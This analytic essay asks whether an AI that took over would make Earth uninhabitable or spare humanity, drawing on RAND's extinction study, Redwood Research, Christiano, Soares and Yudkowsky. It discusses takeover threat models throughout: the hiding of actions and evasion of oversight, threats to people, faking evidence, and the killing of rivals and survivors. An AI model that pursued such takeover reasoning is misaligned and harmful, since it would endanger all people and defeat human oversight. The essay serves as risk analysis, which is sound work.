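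An AI that built its swarm beyond Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but unless it insulated the swarm's inner side, the swarm's heat would be no better for people than losing sunlight. A complete swarm 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth would have a temperature of about 300 K and would radiate about 460 watts of heat onto every square metre of Earth. An extra 172 watts per square metre is enough to cause a moist greenhouse.

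### Leaving a gap for Earth

Earth catches so little sunlight that an AI could spare all of it and lose almost nothing. If Earth has radius R and is a distance d from the Sun, the share that it catches is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

If the Sun were a single point of light, a hole covering this share of the swarm would be enough at any moment to let Earth's sunlight through. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the hole would be 4,900 km wide, and it would have to move as Earth orbits to stay between Earth and the Sun.

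The AI could instead leave a fixed gap along Earth's whole path. This would be a band around the entire swarm, as wide as the hole, and its share of the sphere would be:

(2R × 2πd) / 4πd² = R / d ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

The fixed gap is about 90,000 times larger because it stays open along the whole orbit, while Earth is only ever in one place.

These figures are too small for a real swarm because the Sun is half a degree wide as seen from Earth, not a point. A hole 4,900 km wide at Mercury's distance would show only a tiny part of the Sun, and Earth would get about 1/30,000 of its normal light. The hole would have to be about 860,000 km wide to show the whole Sun.

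| Type of gap | If the Sun were a point | Real Sun, swarm at Mercury's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hole that follows Earth | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fixed band for the whole year | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻³ |

Most of the light that came through the larger hole would miss Earth, and the AI could catch it with more collectors placed around the beam. It would therefore still have to give up only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. If it left the hole without adding those collectors, it would lose about 0.001 percent, and if it left a band instead, it would lose about 0.7 percent.

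Either gap would need constant upkeep. Collectors at Mercury's distance orbit the Sun every 88 days and Earth every 365, so a hole between collectors would move with them and line up with Earth only about once every 116 days. Ordinary collectors would also keep passing through the fixed band, because every free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on each lap.

The AI could turn each collector edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun, or use sheets held up by the pressure of sunlight and steer them out of the way. It would also have to clear away broken collectors and debris. If it stopped, the gap that lets sunlight through to Earth would fill up, even if the AI had no wish to harm anyone. Whether an AI would do this work depends on what it values.

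Another way to spare Earth would be to close the gap and light the planet artificially. If the collectors turned a third of their sunlight into power and the lamps turned half of that power into light, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take about 3 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. Large mirrors could also replace it, with smaller losses. Either system would need as much care as a gap, and people would depend on it completely.

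### Coming back for Earth's core

An industry that collects most of the Sun's light could easily supply the energy needed to reach Earth's deep iron, even if an industry on Earth could not. This weakens the argument that an AI would leave once it ran out of easily mined iron, which depends on the deep iron being too hard to reach.

To get all the iron in the core, the AI would have to take the planet apart. Lifting all of Earth's material out of its own gravity takes about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which humanity would take about 400 billion years to use at its present rate. The Sun emits that much energy in about a week. In the plan for Mercury, only one-thirtieth of the sunlight ends up lifting material. At that efficiency, taking Earth apart would require about seven and a half months of the Sun's output.

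The next table compares Earth with the other rocky planets and the Moon. It counts only the energy needed to overcome gravity.

| Body | Energy to take it apart (J) | Time for the Sun to emit it | Energy per kg of iron (MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 80 minutes | 9 |
| Moon | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 minutes | 18 |
| Mars | 5 × 10³⁰ | 4 hours | 26 |
| Venus | 1.6 × 10³² | 5 days | 110 |
| Earth | 2.5 × 10³² | 8 days | 130 |

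An AI that always chose the iron that took the least energy to mine would start with the asteroids and smaller bodies and leave Earth until last. But Earth has about half of the iron in this table, so a maximiser would have a strong reason to come back for it. Jupiter and the Sun, the other large sources nearby, would take far more energy per kilogram. Iron around other stars might be easier to mine, but using it would not stop the AI from using Earth's as well.

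Waste heat would make taking Earth apart much slower than an estimate based on energy alone. If the AI let the surface reach 2,000 K, the work would take about 17,000 years with half of the power lifting material and half becoming heat, or about 170 years with only 1 percent becoming heat. People would be dead long before the AI reached the core. If half of the power became heat, keeping that heat below the level that causes a moist greenhouse would require spreading the work over about 90 million years.

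## How hard it is to make Earth uninhabitable, and whether extinction requires it

Human extinction, an uninhabitable surface and a planet with no life are different outcomes, and extinction is the easiest to bring about. Taking Earth apart would kill everyone on it, but an AI could also kill everyone and leave the planet habitable. It is therefore a mistake to argue that humans would survive because making Earth uninhabitable is hard.

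### Extinction, an uninhabitable surface and a sterile planet

Humanity could still go extinct after a disaster that some people survive, if the survivors are too few or too scattered to raise a next generation.

Earth's surface would be uninhabitable if people couldn't live anywhere on it without sealed shelters. The best-known limit is for heat, measured as wet-bulb temperature. This is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which reflects both heat and humidity. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 35 °C, sweating no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours. Tests on young adults suggest that people start to overheat at about 31 °C in humid air.

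With 12 K of warming, high ground and the polar regions should stay below these limits, but in a moist greenhouse even the poles would probably be too hot. The last places where people could live outdoors would therefore become too hot between 12 and 42 K of warming.

Sterilising the planet is much harder. The most heat-tolerant microbe known, which comes from a deep-sea vent, can grow at 122 °C, and other microbes live in rock several kilometres underground. Heat takes roughly 30,000 years to spread through a kilometre of rock, so the deepest microbes could survive for a very long time after the last human died.

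| Outcome | What it takes | What could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | The death of every human | Possibly every other species |
| Surface uninhabitable to humans | For example, a wet-bulb temperature that reaches 35 °C everywhere | People in sealed shelters, and many microbes |
| Sterile planet | More than about 122 °C wherever microbes live, including deep rock | Nothing |

Heating the oceans from their average of about 4 °C to 122 °C would take as much energy as humanity uses in a million years at today's rate. The Sun emits that much in less than two seconds. If Balbi and Lingam's formula still held at such temperatures, an industry that kept doubling its energy use would bring the average surface temperature to 122 °C only about four doublings after it had warmed the planet by 12 K. Human industry is far from being able to cause such heating, but an AI's industry could be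 a few years' growth away from it.

### Why humans are hard to wipe out

Humans live on every continent, in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic, and about a thousand people spend each winter in Antarctica. A disaster that destroyed every large city would leave many people unharmed.

Isolation can protect a population even from a disease that spreads around the world. In 1918, influenza killed about a fifth of the people in Western Samoa. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa kept ships from bringing the disease ashore, and nobody there died of it.

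Humanity could also recover from a small number of survivors. Probably no more than a few hundred Polynesians settled New Zealand in about 1300, and by the time James Cook arrived in 1769 there were around 100,000 Māori. Their population had grown by a little over 1 percent a year. At 1 percent, 5,000 survivors would have five million descendants after about 700 years. They would need farmland, water and a tolerable climate, all of which New Zealand had.

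Over their long history, humans and their extinct relatives lived through so many eruptions, epidemics and changes of climate that the chance of natural causes wiping humans out is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. But this is evidence only about dangers that existed at the time, just as the dodo's long survival on Mauritius did not show that it would survive the arrival of sailors.

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity, applied similar reasoning to AI. The contest counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, less than one person in a million and a half. One participant, quoted in AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, thought the contest's most common argument against extinction from AI was that killing all but 5,000 people would be "incredibly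 difficult". Forecasters pointed to the large populations in remote and harsh places. An AI might not bother to attack them, since they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild civilisation.

Scattered communities make extinction very unlikely. Suppose 1,000 isolated communities each have only a 1 percent chance of surviving a catastrophe, and what happens to one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all of them die is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

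The result depends on the communities' chances of survival being independent. They may be roughly independent for bombs, which miss some places, and for diseases, which some islands keep out, but not for a change to the whole planet. If there is a 50 percent chance that Earth becomes too hot for people everywhere, having 1,000 communities instead of ten barely reduces the risk.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

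In 2025, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count collapse or mass death as extinction.

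They examined three threats that people already worry about:

- **Nuclear war.** RAND found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed.
- **Engineered disease.** RAND could not rule this out. The main obstacle for the AI would be communities that cut themselves off when the danger became clear, because it would have to find and kill them some other way. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.
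- **Climate change.** If an AI sped up ordinary climate change, people could move to places that were still habitable, perhaps near the poles. A deliberate effort to heat the planet much further might leave no such places.

Deliberate heating came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as calling it "a true extinction threat", although the researchers were unsure what an AI would contribute to it. The study is awkward to cite in support of the argument about iron, which assumes that ruining the whole planet is too hard, because RAND found that doing so was the clearest way to kill everyone.

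RAND also warned that several threats together could cause extinction when one alone would not. Even if enough people survived to recover, they would be less able to cope with the next natural disaster.

Other experts are more worried about nuclear war. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* assessed 17 threats to health and found that two had "extinction potential" before 2100: nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons. The commission considered both improbable. This doesn't directly contradict RAND, which said only that some people would probably survive a nuclear war. Experts disagree partly because climate models differ on how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere and how long it would block the Sun. Some studies estimate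 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger, which could still leave around three billion alive.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. The goal of causing it.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.
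4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that someone might plausibly build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to. AI systems did not seem close to this at the start of 2026. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that year's International AI Safety Report found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. Axios adds that some AI agents have since acted maliciously without being told to.

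### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extinction risks, published a reply a month after RAND's study came out. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that RAND used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. It would need only enough force to make people stop resisting, and could decide afterwards what to do with them.

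The Observatory's example is the German invasion of the Netherlands in 1940. The bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the country's population of nine million, and the country then surrendered. The occupation supports the Observatory's point more strongly than the surrender does. Over the following years the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, and control of the registries, police and railways made this far easier. Allied armies eventually drove the occupiers out, but after an AI takeover there might be no outside power to do this.

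Some readers defended RAND in the comments. One said that the study deliberately covered only techniques that could kill everyone, and that losing control to an AI wouldn't make nuclear weapons any more capable of that. Another wanted a concrete example of what else the AI might do. The Observatory did not give a detailed one in its reply, partly because it thinks people cannot predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are. Its comparison with an invasion is still useful because it separates the force needed to take power from the force needed to kill the last survivors.

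The Observatory also argues that the AI would be in no hurry, since it might stay in control for billions of years. Survivors who would do well against a single disaster could still die out over time. Suppose that 1,000 hidden communities each have a 90 percent chance of surviving any given year. After 50 years, about five would be left on average, and after a century there would be only about a 3 percent chance that any remained. People could slow the decline by founding new settlements, but human populations rarely grow by more than about 4 percent a year, so they could not keep up with losses of 10 percent a year.

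The yearly losses could come from mines that spread into one valley after another, even if the AI never hunted people. Steller's sea cow, a marine mammal that weighed several tonnes, lived around remote, uninhabited islands in the North Pacific. Europeans first described it in 1741, and within about 27 years it was extinct because fur hunters who stopped at the islands killed it for meat. They had come for the fur of other animals and had no reason to want the sea cow gone.

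The Observatory says that extinction could follow a takeover "if desired", but an indifferent AI would not desire it. For such an AI, AISafety.info's essay raises the stronger objection. The side effects of a technological civilisation are not "confined to a blast radius", and people cannot become immune to them as they can to a disease. Someone who survived a nuclear war on a distant island would still have to deal with the heat of the AI's factories or the loss of sunlight to its solar collectors.

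### How long the AI would need people

An essay from the research group AI Impacts concludes that "murdering all humans is suicide" for an AI that has not replaced the people and supply chains that today's AI systems depend on. People run the power stations and replace the parts that break. Advanced chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a supply chain spread over many countries, with only a few companies at each step. Much of the knowledge involved is in the heads of engineers, who learned it from other engineers.

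RAND reached a similar conclusion about a pandemic. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now needs would "almost certainly shut down", and the AI could not pursue the survivors.

AI Impacts argues that even if a clever AI worked out how to run the whole supply chain by itself, it could not be confident in its plans until it had tried them. AI Impacts also argues that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI might instead persuade or force the right engineers to keep working, but it would then need the cooperation of many people in different countries. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have much less reason to seize power.

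A commenter on the essay objected that it includes no attempt to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so omits obvious partial solutions. For example, an AI that no longer served billions of users could run on a small share of the world's chips and keep the rest as spares. That might give it decades to rebuild the supply chain instead of five to seven years.

The need for human labour could also end without any plan by the AI, because companies have their own commercial reasons to automate mines, power stations and factories. An AI could then take over the machines. In another publication, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

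As long as an AI depends on people, that dependence therefore protects them well. But the argument about iron applies only once the dependence has ended, because an AI that could leave for the asteroids would no longer need people to keep it running.

### Why "hard" does not mean "unlikely"

RAND found that extinction would not be plausible in any of its scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". This is convincing for the threats RAND studied. A nuclear war ends when the weapons run out, and a disease spreads less easily once it has killed most people, so someone would have to deliberately kill the survivors.

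RAND ruled out accidental heating for a different reason. It argued that humans would notice such a large project, so an AI would have to hide it, which it would do only if it meant to cause extinction. This assumes that people who noticed the project could stop it. After an AI takeover they couldn't, so the AI would have no need to hide it.

The next table compares RAND's four requirements with the AI in the argument about iron, after it has taken over and automated its industry.

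| RAND's requirement | The AI in the argument about iron |
|---|---|
| The goal of causing extinction | Not needed if ordinary industry makes Earth uninhabitable |
| Control over physical systems | Already has it |
| The ability to persuade people and hide its actions | Not needed, because people can no longer stop it |
| The ability to run without people | Already has it |

RAND looked at existing threats that an AI might exploit. It did not model an industry that keeps doubling until it covers much of the planet, so its finding that nothing in its scenarios could happen by accident doesn't extend to the heat, shade or loss of farmland that such an industry might cause.

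People have already made large places uninhabitable without trying to. In 1960 the Aral Sea, in Central Asia, was the fourth-largest lake in the world. To grow cotton in the desert, Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed it, and by 2007 it had shrunk to about a tenth of its original size. Destroying the lake on purpose would have been enormously difficult, but the planners managed it because their irrigation system moved that much water every day. Many of them expected the lake to shrink and thought the cotton was worth it.

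An indifferent AI could treat the climate the same way. Calling the damage an accident would be misleading, because the AI would know that its factories were heating the planet.

How well the difficulty of ruining Earth protects people therefore depends on the AI. It protects them well if the AI's industry is no larger than today's, and it also protects them from an AI that builds one mine, collects all the iron it wants and stops. It does little against an AI that routinely moves mountains and uses thousands of times as much energy as humanity does now. Such an AI would have to deliberately move its factories or limit their growth to keep Earth habitable.

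Rats have survived human industry and many deliberate attempts to kill them, but they do well in cities because people keep cities warm and leave food in them. Factories built only for machines would not need to contain food, fresh water, or even air that people could breathe, so the survival of rats is weak evidence that people could live among such factories.

Sealed shelters might keep some people alive after the surface became uninhabitable, but they would need a lot of power. A person needs about 120 watts of food energy on average. If crops turned 2 percent of the light they received into food, and lamps turned half of their electricity into light, each person would need about 12 kilowatts for food alone. A shelter for 5,000 people would need 60 megawatts to grow food, about as much as a small power station produces. It would also need cooling equipment and enough spare parts to last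 for generations. Other ways of producing food might take less energy, but the people inside would still depend on complicated machinery, and on the AI never taking the site for another use.

### Extinction on a planet that stays habitable

An AI could have reasons to kill people long before its industry threatened the climate. Redwood Research treats killing to gain or keep power as a separate danger from industrial expansion, and notes that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. An AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argues that killing them sounds much easier than watching everyone closely enough to catch every attempt.

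This gives an AI a reason to destroy laboratories, chip factories and the cities that support them, but a weaker reason to kill a few hundred Arctic herders, who could not build a superintelligence for many generations. The forecasters' point about remote communities is strongest here. An AI that killed only people who might threaten it, and then moved all its industry to space without blocking Earth's sunlight, could leave enough survivors for humanity to recover. But those survivors would be safe only until they had rebuilt enough industry to seem dangerous again, and an AI that expected this might find it simpler to kill them at the start.

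Humans might also go extinct without any decision to kill them, even if the climate barely changed. Critch and Tsimerman sort possible ways for AI to kill all or nearly all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill: states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. The remaining category is for deaths that none of them intended, and their example is the machine economy that covers farmland with solar panels. In that scenario, people come to think of robots as friends, and some countries give robots legal rights. Robots then join the workforce as legal persons and soon outnumber humans as customers and voters, which leaves governments with little reason to protect farming.

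The example might not lead to extinction, because solar panels would be least useful in cloudy forests, on steep mountains and in the far north, and people there might still be able to hunt, fish or farm. To cause extinction, the machine economy would have to reach those people too, or pollute their food.

Critch and Tsimerman leave out declining birth rates, which could end humanity without killing anyone. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be about half the size of the last, and a population of 8.3 billion would fall below 5,000 after 21 generations, or about 600 years. This would require every community to keep having few children, but groups that had more would soon make up most of the population. Low birth rates alone are therefore unlikely to cause extinction. They would be more dangerous if the AI's industry also kept taking land from the communities that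 were still growing.

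## What sparing Earth would cost and whether an AI would pay

An AI with enough industry to overheat Earth would have to change its plans to keep people alive, but it would give up only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually obtain. Some researchers conclude that many people would probably survive a takeover, because the AI would need only the slightest concern for them to accept that loss. Others think an AI that gained nothing by sparing people would not give up even that much.

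### Why most of the cost is time

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us*, Christiano guesses that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Most of this gain would come from growing faster. Christiano thinks that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year". Redwood Research thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. It estimates that AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they will eventually have.

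Neither explains how to calculate the delay, but a simple model shows when a month would be plausible. Suppose industry doubles every year both on Earth and in space, and the AI closes its factories on Earth before they do much harm. It will need about a month to grow back to its earlier size if those factories make up 6 percent of its industry, and a year if they make up half. A month is therefore plausible for an AI that has already moved most of its industry into space, but too short for one that still depends on Earth.

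Any delay in leaving Earth permanently reduces the number of galaxies an AI could reach, because the universe is expanding. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that nothing leaving Earth now could ever reach the most distant galaxies, even at the speed of light. About 20 billion galaxies are still reachable, and roughly three become unreachable every year. By volume, the reachable part of the universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, or one part in 60 billion a month. The proportion lost is much the same for spacecraft that travel at only 2 percent of the speed of light. These figures assume that the expansion will keep accelerating, as most cosmologists expect.

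One part in 60 billion is still about a quarter of a galaxy, or at least ten billion stars. Earth's iron is a far smaller share. If other stars contain as large a share of iron as the Sun, Earth has about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ of all the iron within reach. An AI would lose more iron than Earth contains if it delayed its expansion by a millionth of a second. A patient maximiser that could reach other galaxies would therefore lose almost nothing by leaving Earth's iron in the ground, and far more by slowing down.

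An AI that could not leave the solar system or extract iron from the Sun would give up much more by sparing Earth. Earth has about half of the iron in the rocky planets, so this AI would give up about half of its iron supply if it left Earth alone forever.

### Cheaper ways to keep people alive

Redwood Research compares three options, of which preserving Earth would require an AI to give up the most. Keeping people's bodies alive somewhere, such as in a shelter, would require less. Keeping people only as uploads, which are computer simulations made by scanning their brains, would require the least. Ord's figures can be used to express these losses as delays.

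| Option | Share of long-run resources | Delay that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving Earth | Probably under one billionth | Under 5 years |
| Keeping people alive in shelters | Less than preserving Earth | No separate estimate |
| Keeping people only as uploads | About one trillionth, perhaps less | About 2 days |

Shelters would also use much less energy than a living planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* (If Anyone Builds It). That is less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing everyone's food under lamps, at about 12 kilowatts per person, would take more than 100 times as much power, but still less than a thousandth of Earth's sunlight. An AI that wanted people to survive but had no interest in forests or oceans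 would have little reason to preserve the whole planet.

People disagree about whether uploads would count as survivors. Redwood Research counts people as survivors if they agree to the procedure, or would agree if they thought about it carefully. Soares thinks most people would consider it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and kept copies of their brains.

### How much concern would be enough

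Suppose an AI values everything it could obtain at 1, and its value rises in proportion to its resources. Sparing humans costs it a share c of those resources, and their survival is worth w to it. It will spare them if:

(1 − c) + w > 1, which means w > c

For a month's delay, c is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. An AI that put a billionth of its total value on human survival would easily accept that delay, and could accept one of nearly five years. At a trillionth, it would not accept even a month, but it might upload people instead.

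A commenter on Redwood Research's essay imagines an AI that loses one point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so the commenter expects it to slow its expansion to save them. But by Ord's figures, thousands of stars become unreachable every second, so this AI would accept a delay of about half an hour at most.

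The same AI would readily leave a gap in its Dyson swarm for Earth's sunlight, because it would lose only a tiny fraction of one star's light. But it would need to slow down first, because its factories could overheat the planet years before the swarm was big enough to need a gap.

### Why a low price may not be enough

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* replies to the argument that sparing Earth would take few of an AI's resources. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation he co-founded. The essay is aimed at people who want faster AI development and who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

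Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion. Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 things, he could buy only a little over two billion of them, and there are far more possible things to buy than that.

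The stranger could offer Arnault something in return, but Yudkowsky compares this to selling him a biscuit for $77. Arnault might enjoy the biscuit, but he can buy one elsewhere for much less. People sometimes answer with comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia can make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns in 26 hours, while Sylvania needs 50 hours. If Freedonia makes more buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

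This calculation assumes that the Sylvanians keep their land, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia could take it and produce even more. People could keep their sunlight through trade only if they used it to make something the AI valued more than what its own machines could make with the same light. Horses were once useful too, but many were slaughtered when cars became cheaper than feeding them.

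If Anyone Builds It makes the same point with a pile of 41 stones. Keeping one at home would take almost no effort, but hardly anyone does it. Christiano notes, on the other hand, that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including protecting the environment, helping strangers and respecting gods they don't believe in. Both are right about people, who ignore nearly all the projects that would take few resources but still carry out a great many. The outcome therefore depends on whether human survival would be among the projects an AI chose to spend resources on.

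MIRI's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could certainly spend $77 if he wanted to, and that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Likewise, the size of the solar system has little effect on whether an AI would spare Earth. An AI that cared about people could keep them alive on a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so it wouldn't need a large solar system to do so.

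Yudkowsky and his critics therefore agree about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Redwood Research also expects everyone to die if AIs with effectively all the power have no reason to keep humans alive. Christiano accepts that this could happen but thinks it is less likely than several other ways an AI could cause mass death. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly about people, and whether that would save them.

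### Where slight concern might come from

Redwood Research estimates a roughly 85 percent chance that an AI that took over would have at least a small reason to keep people alive. The commenter who gave the example about stars puts the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reason could be that the AI cares about people or that it expects someone else to reward it for sparing them.

Christiano thinks an AI could easily end up caring a little about people. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they spend more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures. AI developers also train their systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well. Training can produce a messy mixture of preferences, and only a very small part of it would have to favour people.

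Soares replies that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. An AI might replace existing humans with something similar that it liked better, or grant people's wishes so carelessly that they ruined themselves. He compares such an AI to people who protect the environment but would also like to end the suffering of wild animals, which would mean changing those animals a great deal. In *But why would the AI kill us*, he argues that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it fully safe.

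Christiano is unconvinced by this, because someone who wants to help a creature and learns that it hates the help will usually try something else. An AI that could talk to people would know that they didn't want it to kill or replace them. Soares conceded during their exchange that there might be at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI would keep existing people alive and change them to suit itself.

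The argument against AI kindness that Christiano takes most seriously is that training might remove any kindness that hurt an AI's performance. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to work out when it didn't benefit them, but developers keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. Christiano thinks training would remove kindness only if it were a disadvantage during training, and developers generally reward it.

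An indifferent AI might still spare people if it expected to sell them, alive or as brain scans, to aliens it met as it spread through space. Soares considers this plausible. But the aliens would have to want these particular people, and the commenter doubts that many would, since they could create a trillion happy beings of another kind instead. The commenter still thinks this is the likeliest reason for an AI to spare people, and gives it a 5 to 10 percent chance.

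A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties never communicate but each acts on its prediction of what the other will do. Some interpretations of physics imply that there are other branches of the universe where people succeeded in building a safe AI. Those people might use some of their resources to make paperclips, expecting a paperclip maximiser in this branch to spare the people here in return. Soares objects that they would do better to use the resources directly on what they value. Christiano answers that the trade would require very few resources, and that people would willingly give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive.

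A surviving civilisation could also run simulations of AIs that believe they have just taken over, and reward the ones that spare their humans. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi traces this idea to a 2007 post by Rolf Nelson. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people just in case. If it thought it had a one in a million chance of being tested, and the reward was worth a ten-thousandth of the reachable universe, then sparing people would be worth 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe to it, about six times what it would lose from a month's delay.

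Soares doubts that enough simulators would care about humans in particular to reward an AI for sparing them. An AI might also worry that the test's makers would reward ruthlessness instead.

Even without a simulation, an AI might keep its creators alive so that any aliens it met would see it as safe to deal with. This would work only if the aliens could check how the creators were doing. If they couldn't, the AI might save resources by killing everyone and faking the evidence.

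Most of these outside rewards would do little to protect Earth. An AI that hoped to sell humans to aliens in a billion years could scan some brains, store the data, continue its industrial expansion, and decide later whether to bring anyone back. Only a buyer or simulator who insisted on living people on a habitable planet would give the AI a reason to preserve one.

### Impatience and rivals

All these estimates assume the AI is patient, so a month's delay matters only because a few stars move out of reach. But an AI might prefer results sooner, as many people do. If it valued results 1 percent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.08 percent of the total value by delaying everything a month, which is 50 million times what a patient AI would lose.

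Redwood Research notes that impatience would also make takeover less likely. An impatient AI would care less about rewards that came long after a takeover, and might prefer to accept a deal with humans straight away.

Competition has a similar effect. If an AI's industry doubles every year, a month's delay reduces its output at any later date by about 6 percent. By the same arithmetic, Binder finds that a country with a two-year head start in automating its economy would have four times its rival's production.

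If one of two equally large AIs delays its growth by a month to spare Earth, its share of their combined output falls from 50 percent to about 48.6 percent. If they later divide the universe in that proportion, the AI that delayed gets nearly 3 percent less than it would have had. If they instead go to war and the larger side wins, the AI that delayed could lose everything.

| Situation | Cost of a month's delay |
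|---|---|
| Patient AI without rivals | 1 part in 60 billion |
| AI that values results 1 percent less for each year of waiting | 1 part in 1,200 |
| AI in a race with an equal rival, with output doubling every year | 1 part in 35 |

An AI that put a billionth of its total value on human survival would spare Earth in the first case but not in the others. Whether it spares Earth therefore depends much more on rivalry and impatience than on whether it has run out of easily obtained iron. Earth's iron is a negligible share of what a patient AI could reach, but an AI in a hurry would want Earth's iron, factories and power stations because they were already within reach.

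With faster growth, an AI would lose more output for each day of delay. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week. At that speed, an AI that fell a month behind would have about 5 percent of the output it would otherwise have had. But it might need less time to move its industry off Earth. Christiano thinks that people who expect very fast growth, as MIRI does, should expect a delay of hours or days. If output doubled every week and sparing Earth delayed the AI by half a day, it would lose about 5 percent of its output, nearly the same as for a month's delay with yearly doubling.

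If both AIs agreed to delay, neither would fall behind, and each would lose only one part in 60 billion. But each would gain by breaking the agreement. Binder expects the same problem to stop countries from agreeing to ban automated industry, because any country that went ahead would soon be vastly richer. AIs might be better than countries at keeping agreements. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that AIs could inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. But an AI might not want to reveal so much about itself to a rival.

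Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If the war were as short as Soares expects, the winner could go back to being patient. People would then survive only if the fighting had not ruined Earth.

### Reasons to kill that have nothing to do with material

An AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival, as Soares expects. Christiano doubts that a powerful AI would need to. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us* adds that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, which would not take many resources compared with keeping the person alive.

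The danger is greater from a weaker AI, which might be unable to guard everyone. It might threaten to kill people unless they gave in, and then carry out the threat. It might also release a disease to weaken governments before trying to take over, and several AIs could try this and fail before one succeeded. But a weak AI would also have reasons to limit the killing. It would still depend on human labour, and Redwood Research points out that it might want to keep human allies for a while.

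People who saw an AI's factories overheating the planet would probably fight back if they could. An AI that had been willing to let them live might then kill them to protect its factories. Sparing people could therefore require the AI to disarm them or persuade them that they were safe, as well as accept a short delay.

Finally, an AI might want to harm people or change them beyond recognition. Training constantly involves humans, so an AI could end up with strong but unkind preferences about them. When keeping people alive takes so few resources, a slight dislike could lead an AI to harm them as easily as a slight fondness could lead it to spare them. Redwood Research considers active motives to kill unlikely and puts the chance that they cause extinction at 4 percent.

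### How many people might die

Taking these dangers together, Redwood Research estimates that if misaligned AIs (those that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions) take over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 percent chance of human extinction.

| Cause | Estimated chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% |
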